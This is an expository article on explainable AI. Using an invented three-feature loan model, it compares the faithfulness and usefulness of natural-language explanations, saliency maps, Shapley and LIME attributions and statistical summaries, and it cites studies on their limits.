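# Natural-language explanations of automated decisions compared with visual and statistical explanations

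## What an explanation of an automated decision has to do

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use software to make decisions about people, or to advise whoever makes them. Such software usually contains a trained model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and returns an output such as a score, a category or a piece of text. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in the function until its outputs fit a large stock of past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid. The finished model may contain a few numbers or many billions, and even the people who built one of the larger models cannot tell why it produced a particular output just by inspecting its numbers.

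Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why an automated system made a decision. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) draws on more than 250 social science publications and treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, though the answer need not be in words. Researchers have produced explanations as sentences, coloured pictures, lists of scores and tables of figures. These forms differ in what they can convey, how well they match the model and what readers do with them.

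### Model A and its applicant

A small invented case makes the differences easier to check. Suppose a lender uses a model, Model A, that looks at three yes/no facts about each applicant: a late payment on the credit record (L), high debt (D) and a short time in the current job (T). Each fact counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The model computes

Score = 80 − 10L − 10D − 5T − 20(L × D)

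and the lender approves any loan that scores 60 or more. The product L × D equals 1 only when both facts hold, so the model takes off the extra 20 points for the combination of late payment and high debt, over and above what it takes off for each.

All three facts count against the applicant, so her score is 80 − 10 − 10 − 5 − 20 = 35, and the lender refuses the loan. Three yes/no facts allow only eight possible kinds of applicant, so a small table can show the model's whole behaviour.

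| Late payment | High debt | Score, longer job tenure | Score, short job tenure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 80 | 75 | approved |
| yes | no | 70 | 65 | approved |
| no | yes | 70 | 65 | approved |
| yes | yes | 40 | 35 | refused |

Short tenure always costs five points and never changes an outcome.

A natural-language explanation of the refusal might read: "The model refused the loan because the record shows both a late payment and high debt. If either had been absent, it would have approved the loan." A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, here −20 for late payment, −20 for high debt and −5 for short tenure. These add up to the 45 points that separate the applicant from someone with a clean file. A common method splits the joint penalty for late payment and high debt equally between them. A saliency map shows the same numbers as colour.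 On a printed copy of the application, the words "late payment" and "high debt" would appear in dark red and "short tenure" in pale pink. On a photograph, the colour would lie over groups of pixels. A statistical summary describes the model as a whole or its certainty. Examples include accuracy rates, confidence levels and statements such as "Model A refuses two of the eight possible kinds of applicant."

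### One decision or the whole model

The first three examples explain one refusal, while the summary covers every possible applicant. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) say that an explanation of a single decision suits someone who will review each decision, while a description of the whole model suits someone who has to check it before it runs without human review. For Model A the two differ little, because one sentence ("it refuses everyone with both a late payment and high debt, and nobody else") covers all its decisions. For a model with millions of numbers, an explanation that is right for one case may be wrong for the next.

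In conversation people move from one to the other. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs. More detail about the picture would not help here. The answer has to come from the training examples, in which almost every eight-legged animal was labelled "spider".

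Explaining a decision also differs from defending it. Miller uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how it was reached. "People with heavy debts default more often, so the refusal was prudent" is a justification, and it could be true even if the model did not use data on debt. An accurate explanation may instead expose a bad decision, such as a refusal based on a late payment that the bank recorded by mistake. A reader who mistakes a justification for an explanation will believe she knows how the model reached its decision, when she knows only that someone can defend it.

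### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Explanations are usually judged by their plausibility and faithfulness, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

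Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the model. The sentence about the refused loan is a mild example, because it gives the correct outcome but omits the five points for short tenure.

Simulatability, a third standard, is how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of the model's output on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people study some examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, and predict what the model does with an altered version of that input. In both tests people first make their predictions without explanations,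 and the measure is the difference:

Simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A reader who knows only that Model A refused the applicant with all three marks might naturally guess that two marks are enough for a refusal. This guess correctly predicts the decision for five of the seven other combinations. It fails for the two applicants who have short tenure and just one other mark, since both score 65. The sentence about late payment and high debt corrects those two predictions, raising accuracy from 5/7 to 7/7, or by about 29 percentage points.

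The three standards often go together, which makes it tempting to measure one and assume the others. Each can also occur alone.

The easiest explanation to produce is one that is plausible but doesn't meet the other requirements. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which developers train a separate component to imitate explanations written by people. The component learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its text reports what the model did. For Model A, it might write that the applicant's income was too low for the repayments. Most people would accept that, but Model A has no income field, so a reader who relied on the explanation would predict new cases badly.

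The evidence so far suggests that readers are not very good at judging whether an explanation helps them predict a model. Hase and Bansal asked students with some training in computer science or statistics to rate explanations on a seven-point scale, and found no evidence that the ratings predicted who would later anticipate the model correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. As the researchers acknowledge, that range is consistent with a modest link, but it doesn't support judging explanations by asking people whether they like them.

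Fluent wording is not a reliable sign of a good explanation either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested verbalised attributions, which are sentences that report the result of a feature-attribution method. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and another language model tried to predict their answers to follow-up questions. A stiff template that quoted the passage's most influential sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Smoother prose, written by a language model from the attribution results, raised them by only about 2 points. Because the predictor was a language model, these results may not hold for people.

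A faithful explanation may seem odd to the reader. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers the notices lenders must send after refusing credit, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for her score, the notice must list "age of automobile", even though she may see no connection with creditworthiness. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted against her, so the notice may be of little use for prediction.

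Even a complete and simple account can fail on that last point. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a user study that included a linear bag-of-words model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Participants could edit the texts and watch the predictions and explanations change. Afterwards, they predicted the model's output on new texts slightly better than chance, and access to explanations made no detectable difference.

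The remaining combination, an explanation that predicts well but is unfaithful, does the most damage. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They then explained it with if-then rules that replaced race and gender with prior jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. The rules matched the model's output on 98.2% of test cases because the facts they used were correlated with race and gender. Of the law students who saw only these rules, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself. Each group had only about ten people, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

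A short proof in the same paper shows that even an explanation that matches the model in every case can name the wrong feature. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ always take the same value, and the model outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0. The explanation "the output is 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0" agrees with the model in every case, although the model uses x₂.

The bail rules were plausible as well as predictive, but an explanation can be predictive without being plausible. Suppose the lender's branch happens to use green forms for customers with both a late payment and high debt. "Model A refuses green forms" then predicts every refusal. Few people would believe this explanation, and they would be right, because the color of the form is not an input to the model.

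Researchers disagree about whether simulatability deserves its own name. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answers. This is reasonable because an accurate account of a process should help with prediction, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test cases. The bail rules would do very well on ordinary defendants, and might fail only if the tester changed a defendant's race and nothing else in the file.

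Hong and Roth give a second reason for distinguishing the terms. They tested self-explanations, which the answering model writes itself. In one version, the model reasoned step by step before answering. For one of the three models, this text raised the predictor's exact matches by 24.0 points. It still raised them by 18.2 points on average when the predictor had to guess the other models' answers. So roughly three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage and the question, which any competent reader could have used, and had little to do with that model.

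### Who reads the explanation

How much each standard matters depends on what the reader wants to do. The applicant the lender refused wants to know whether to contest the decision and what to change before she applies again. A notice that listed "late payment, level of debt, length of employment" would correctly name three factors that Model A scored. But it could also persuade her to wait a year in the same job, which would raise her score only from 35 to 40, and she would be refused again. She needs a counterfactual, which states what the output would have been if the input had differed in a specific way. In her case, it would tell her that without the high debt, her score would have been 65.

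European law comes closer to giving her one. In Austria, a mobile phone operator turned a customer away after an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court, states that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard, but that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so a readable explanation must also be accurate. Neither Model A's formula alone nor a readable story about income would therefore be enough.

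The professional, here a loan officer who sees the score as advice, must instead decide whether to follow this particular refusal. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers on people in this position, with tasks that range from loan approval to medical diagnosis. An explanation that improves their decisions is useful, but it need not be faithful, so better decisions are poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap misreported what the model had relied on.

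Researchers disagree about how far an explainer may exploit this. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who believes that an explanation shows how a model assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. Their view seems safer for loan decisions. A loan officer who believes the explanation about low income may ask for payslips and never look at the late payment that the bank recorded in error.

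Developers read explanations to find faults. In Model A, a developer would suspect the extra 20 points for late payment combined with high debt, which may reflect how borrowers really behave or a quirk in the old loans. An explanation that left out those points to please a customer would hide the possible fault, so the developer can tolerate an inelegant explanation far more easily than an unfaithful one.

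The auditor checks the model on behalf of a regulator, a court or the lender's own board, and wants to know how it treats whole groups of people. A single refusal cannot show this, so the auditor needs an accurate description of the whole model and preferably a way to query it. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six further participants query the bail model using tools that could break down its predictions by race and gender, and only one of the six still trusted it.

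## How saliency maps, feature attributions and statistical summaries are computed

To compute saliency maps, feature attributions and statistical summaries, a program either feeds a trained model altered inputs and records how the output changes, or takes derivatives of the model's formula to measure the effect of very small input changes. The methods differ in which alterations they use and how they combine the results. For the refusal by Model A, the lender's three-question scoring formula, standard calculations can attribute anything from 0 to −30 points to the late payment.

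### Input gradients

A derivative measures how fast the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of derivatives for all the inputs. In Model A, the derivative for late payment is −10 − 20D. The applicant has high debt, so D = 1 and the derivative is −30. The derivatives for high debt and short tenure are −30 and −5.

These numbers correctly predict what happens if a single fact changes. Without the late payment, her score would rise by 30 points, from 35 to 65, and she would get the loan. (Derivatives are usually accurate only for tiny changes, but Model A's formula is linear in each fact when the others stay fixed.) The numbers can't be read as shares of her total penalty, because they add up to −65 and her score is only 45 points below that of an applicant with a clean file. The gradient counts the joint penalty of 20 points twice, once under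 late payment and once under high debt.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to draw saliency maps over photographs. Their network computed a score S_c(I) for an image I in each of 1,000 categories. Close to a particular image, such a score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I

The program finds w by backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies derivatives during training. In a color photograph each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and so three derivatives. The program drops their signs and keeps the largest:

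M(i, j) = max over colors of |w(i, j, color)|

The bright pixels in a saliency map are those where a small change would alter the category's score most. The map is quick to compute because it takes only one backward pass through the network. It leaves out the sign of each pixel's effect, so a bright pixel may count for or against the category.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps can look almost the same whichever category they are meant to explain. In *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), one such method produced nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog in a photograph. The paper's own method works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels.

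Networks that recognize photographs usually contain convolutional layers, which scan the image for many small patterns. For each pattern k, the layer produces a feature map A_k, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the category's score y_c with respect to every cell of the grid and averages over the Z cells to get one weight per pattern:

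α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

Map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Suppose a network detects just two patterns, floppy ears with a weight of 0.5 for "dog" and whiskers with a weight of −0.3. In a cell where the ears pattern has the value 4 and the whiskers pattern 1, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. In a cell where the values are 0 and 5, the sum is −1.5. Selvaraju and colleagues replace negative sums with 0 on the map because those places probably belong to another category, here the cat.

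Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In two of the Grad-CAM paper's networks, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network.

Selvaraju and colleagues used saliency maps to draw a box around the main object in a picture. On the same network, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5% and input gradients had one of 61.1%. This test measures whether a map covers the object, but a network may also use the background. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports an example in which its method highlighted the leaf as well as the cabbage butterfly.

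### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from a flaw in plain gradients. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x alone raised the output above 0. Model A's decision has the same problem. The score of 35 is well below the pass mark of 60, so a tiny change in any of the three facts would not change the refusal, and the gradient of the decision (as opposed to the score) is zero for all three.

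Their remedy is to choose a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features, and to collect gradients all the way from there to the actual input. For images the baseline is often a black picture. With x as the input, x′ as the baseline and F as the model, the attribution for feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For Model A, let the baseline be the clean file, with all three facts at 0. Along the path from the baseline to the applicant, L, D and T all equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The derivative for late payment is −10 − 20α, which averages −20 along the path, so late payment gets an attribution of −20. High debt also gets −20, and short tenure gets −5. The attributions add up to −45, which is the applicant's output of 35 minus the baseline's output of 80. Sundararajan and colleagues call this equality completeness, and it holds for every model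 whose derivatives exist almost everywhere. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

### LIME

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. A bank that rents its scoring system may have none, and can only submit cases and read off the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for this situation. The program

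1. describes the case as a list of parts that are present, such as words in a text or patches in a photograph;
2. switches off random selections of parts, by deleting the words or graying out the patches;
3. runs the model on each altered case;
4. weights each altered case by its closeness to the original;
5. fits a weighted sum of the parts to the model's outputs, using no more than a set number of parts.

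The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²)

where f is the model, g the weighted sum, z an altered case and d(x, z) its distance from the original case x. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

For Model A's applicant, switching off her three marks in every possible combination produces the eight kinds of applicant. If all eight count equally, the best fit is 85 − 20L − 20D − 5T. If σ is so small that only applicants who differ from her in a single mark influence the fit, it approaches 100 − 30L − 30D − 5T. So the choice of σ alone can change the coefficient for late payment from −20 to −30. The fit with equal weights also gives her a score of 40, while the model gave her 35.

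Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. The parts it uses to explain a prediction may be unsuitable. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible for the label. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum of the parts will match it.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features in a method they call SHAP. If F is the set of all features and S a set that leaves out feature i, its value is

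φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in the output when i joins the features in S. Writing out the orders is easier. Each order starts from the clean file, which has a score of 80, and adds the applicant's three marks one at a time.

| Order in which the marks arrive | Late payment | High debt | Short tenure |
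|---|---|---|---|
| L, D, T | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| L, T, D | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| D, L, T | −30 | −10 | −5 |
| D, T, L | −30 | −10 | −5 |
| T, L, D | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| T, D, L | −30 | −10 | −5 |
| Average | −20 | −20 | −5 |

The joint penalty of 20 points counts toward whichever of late payment and high debt is added later. Each is added later than the other in three of the six orders, so its average includes half the penalty, or −10, plus the −10 it contributes by itself. The three averages sum to −45, which is 35 − 80.

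Six orders are easy to list, but the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion with 30 features. SHAP programs therefore estimate the values from samples. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a LIME-style model using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. For Model A, these weights make the fit match the model's scores for both the clean file and the applicant exactly, and the fitted formula is 80 − 20L − 20D − 5T.

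Most models can't run with a feature missing, so f(S) also needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over cases that share the known features. To reduce computation, programs often assume the features are independent and fill the gaps with values from other cases. This may produce inputs that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that a model's behavior on such inputs can distort the attributions.

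### Summaries of the whole model

An auditor who wants one figure per feature can average the absolute attributions over many cases. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the clean file is the baseline, the average is 7.5 points for late payment, 7.5 for high debt and 2.5 for short tenure. These averages don't reveal the joint penalty, because a model that deducted 15 points for late payment and 15 for high debt, with no extra penalty for the combination, would produce the same three figures.

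Permutation importance uses accuracy instead. A program shuffles one column of the data, such as late payment, so that each applicant gets someone else's entry, and measures how many more mistakes the model makes. Model A's example doesn't record who repaid, so the program can't count mistakes, but it can count how many decisions change. On average, shuffling either late payment or high debt changes a quarter of the decisions, while shuffling job tenure changes none. Short tenure therefore has an importance of 2.5 on one measure and 0 on the other. Both values are correct because the first measures importance to the score and the second measures importance to the decision.

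A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature takes each of its values. For a value v and n cases, it plots

PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, the other inputs of each case)

Model A's average score is 72.5 without a late payment and 52.5 with one. This 20-point drop is the average of a 10-point drop for applicants without high debt and a 30-point drop for those with it.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different objection. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients can all give weight to a suppressor, a variable with no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates a dressed person's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from the reading on a scale. The weight of the clothes may be statistically unrelated to body weight, yet it receives a large attribution. This seems right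 as a description of the model, which does use the weight of the clothes. But a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the attribution that heavier or lighter clothes are linked to body weight.

Confidence scores describe a single output. An image classifier usually obtains them from its category scores with the softmax formula, which Simonyan and colleagues give as

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S)

where the sum runs over all the categories. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading category a confidence of 66.5%. If the other two scores fall to 0 and −1, its confidence rises to 84.4%, although its own score is still 2. The figure carries no information about which inputs mattered. Nor does the formula guarantee that a model is right 84% of the time when it reports 84%, which someone has to check against real outcomes.

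### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values explain the difference between a model's output and a baseline output, so changing the baseline changes the attributions. These are the Shapley values for the same refusal, calculated against four baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Late payment | High debt | Short tenure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 80 | −20 | −20 | −5 | −45 |
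| High debt only | 70 | −30 | 0 | −5 | −35 |
| Late payment only | 70 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −35 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 62.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 | −2.5 | −27.5 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. In the second row, high debt gets 0 because the applicant and the baseline both have it, so it can't account for any difference between them. A loan officer who saw only that row might tell the applicant that her debt made no difference, even though she would have got the loan without it.

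The choice of baseline also affects attributions for images. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients assign those pixels zero attribution even if a black shape determines the category. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline with a score near zero, but several baselines may qualify. An attribution published without its baseline is hard to interpret, and a lender could pick whichever baseline makes a sensitive feature's attribution small.

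### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change when they are replaced.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized trained networks one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which could only memorize the answers. Guided Backpropagation still put positive values across most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced pictures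 much like the Guided Backpropagation maps.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which contains the bird. But the signs of the values were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to about zero almost immediately. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed this change.

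*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to random weights. This suggests that Guided Backpropagation fails because it alters the gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) is more skeptical of the test. It used artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. An ordinary photograph may contain only one prominent object, leaving little else for a map to highlight.

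I would still not use Guided Backpropagation to look for faults in a network that classifies ordinary photographs, the setting in which it failed.

### Disagreement between methods and between models

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on Model A if they share a baseline, but they can differ on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credit the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

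Mathematical proofs can single out an attribution method only under certain conditions, and researchers dispute which conditions an explanation ought to meet. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions of a certain form with three properties: they sum to the right total, give nothing to absent features, and never fall for a feature whose contribution has grown. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was also unique, under other conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four new sets of conditions that do single the method out.

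Attributions can also vary when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Signal or noise?* reports on networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained on the same data from different random starting points. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52, and 0.57 for the fairly simple task of recognizing a normal heart rhythm. The networks may have relied on different parts of the signal, in which case every map could be faithful to its own network. A cardiologist using the maps to learn which parts of a heartbeat matter would still get a different answer after each retraining.

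*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, argues that better methods cannot remove this problem when features are closely correlated. It proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose annual income and monthly salary carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on salary. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and salary first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A computer has checked the proof, so a logical error is unlikely. In practice, a lender would do better to report income and salary as one item.

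### What attributions cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a reader can infer from a feature's attribution how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

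A model with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the baseline is an income of zero, and the applicant earns 30,000. Consider two possible models:

- Model B starts at 50 points, falls steadily to 40 at an income of 20,000, then rises by one point per thousand.
- Model C starts at 50 points, rises steadily to 60 at an income of 20,000, then falls by one point per thousand.

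Models B and C both give the applicant 50 points, the same as the baseline, so by completeness the attribution for income must be 0 in both. The attribution therefore doesn't show that a raise would help her under Model B but hurt her under Model C.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pair of local behaviors. For whatever pattern a model follows near the applicant, and whatever attribution one cares to name, some model has both. They state the result in terms of a reader who must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near the applicant or that it falls. Specificity is the reader's chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each taken for the least favorable model. Then

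specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this sense the attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case and that the baseline includes values outside that neighborhood. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to vary freely away from the applicant, as moderately sized neural networks are, and that the reader knows nothing else about how training picks a model from that family. Real training might favor well-behaved models, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved individual features up and down to find the true answers. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

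Despite the theorem, the attributions still sum to the correct total, and for a linear model they describe its behavior exactly. Plain gradients also remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem does not cover Model A, because its features are yes/no, but its Shapley values can be misread in the same way. A reader who took −20 for late payment as the effect of removing it would predict a score of 55 and another refusal, when the score would actually be 65.

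Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough such queries will detect whether a feature matters, provided there is a limit to how fast the output can change. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features. In their example, checking whether a group of ten pixels affects the output takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. If a refused applicant is described by three yes/no facts, seven runs cover every other combination of those facts.

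### The case for attributions

Defenders of these methods can point out that researchers could find all the failures above because attributions are calculations. A program derives them from the model by a published rule, so another person with the same model and settings can repeat the work. Researchers can also test the rule by scrambling the weights, changing the baseline or inventing a model with a known answer. LIME's results can vary between runs because it draws its altered cases at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call it fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the uncertainty in its fits "should not be overlooked." Fixing the random draws makes a run repeatable, but the draws may still be unrepresentative.

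LIME also provides a measure of its own error. The fit with equal weights for Model A misses each of the eight scores by exactly 5 points, and a lender could print that figure beside the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the error so that readers know when the model is too nonlinear for a weighted sum to approximate well.

Researchers have also used these methods to find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME gave large weights to words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this fault. An attribution that exposes such a fault may still not be good enough to advise an applicant on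 what to change.

Tests of saliency maps conflict, which makes being testable less of an advantage. Kares, Speith and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025). Guided Backpropagation had the best results on mathematical measures of quality, but it had failed the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues and was not the method that helped participants most. A developer should therefore choose a test that matches the intended use and be wary of a general quality score.

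Some recent work tries to improve the altered inputs, because a photograph with gray patches looks unlike anything in the model's training data. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, use generative models to remove or change whole objects in a picture, or topics in a text, and then run LIME, Kernel SHAP and two related methods. They report that this raised the fidelity of the explanations by 56.8% on average. In their checks, the generated inputs had the requested content about 97% of the time. However, if the generative model changes the background while removing a car, the attribution for the car will include the effect of the new background.

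## How natural-language explanations are produced

Developers produce natural-language explanations in four ways: they put attributions (scores for how much each input contributed to a decision) into words, train a text generator on explanations written by people, ask a language model to explain its own answer, or train a second model to describe the numbers inside the model that made the decision. All four can produce the same fluent sentence about a refused loan, so the wording doesn't show which method was used. A more useful test is whether the sentence would have changed if the model had reached its decision differently.

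### Attributions put into words

A verbalised attribution starts from a list of features and their scores. The simplest way to write one is to fill the blanks in a fixed template. With the Shapley values for Model A's applicant, a template might produce:

"This application scored 45 points less than one with a clean file. The attribution method assigns 20 of those points to the late payment, 20 to the high debt and 5 to the short time in the current job."

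The numbers and feature names come from the attribution program, and a developer wrote everything else in advance. If Model A took off 15 points for short tenure, the 5 in the sentence would change to 15 and the total to 55. The sentence therefore matches the attribution scores, but how well those scores reflect the model depends on the attribution method. The fixed wording can still be wrong, for example if it turns the scores into a claim that the total would have been 20 points higher without the late payment, when it would have been 30 points higher.

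Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, mention an earlier template system that put LIME results for a credit dataset into words. Their own study dealt with texts, in which every word has a score and a full list would be unreadable. The program has to choose which words to mention, and they measure how much of the attribution survives:

Coverage = total size of the scores mentioned / total size of all the scores

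A sentence about Model A that named only the late payment and the high debt would cover 40 of the 45 points, or 89%.

The study explained the output of two classifiers built on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting texts. One labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. Integrated gradients supplied the word scores. Feldhus and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation:

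- a heatmap over the text;
- an extract of important words, picked by a separately trained model and used only for the reviews;
- a template, filled by a program that searched for high-scoring words and phrases;
- a paragraph written by GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, from a prompt that gave each word's score in brackets after it.

Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics took part, and seven of them judged each of the 80 reviews and 120 articles. They read the text with one explanation, guessed the classifier's label, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

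| | Heatmap | Extract | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: correct guesses | 91% | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct guesses | 80% | – | 80% | 78% |
| News: helpfulness | 5.26 | – | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

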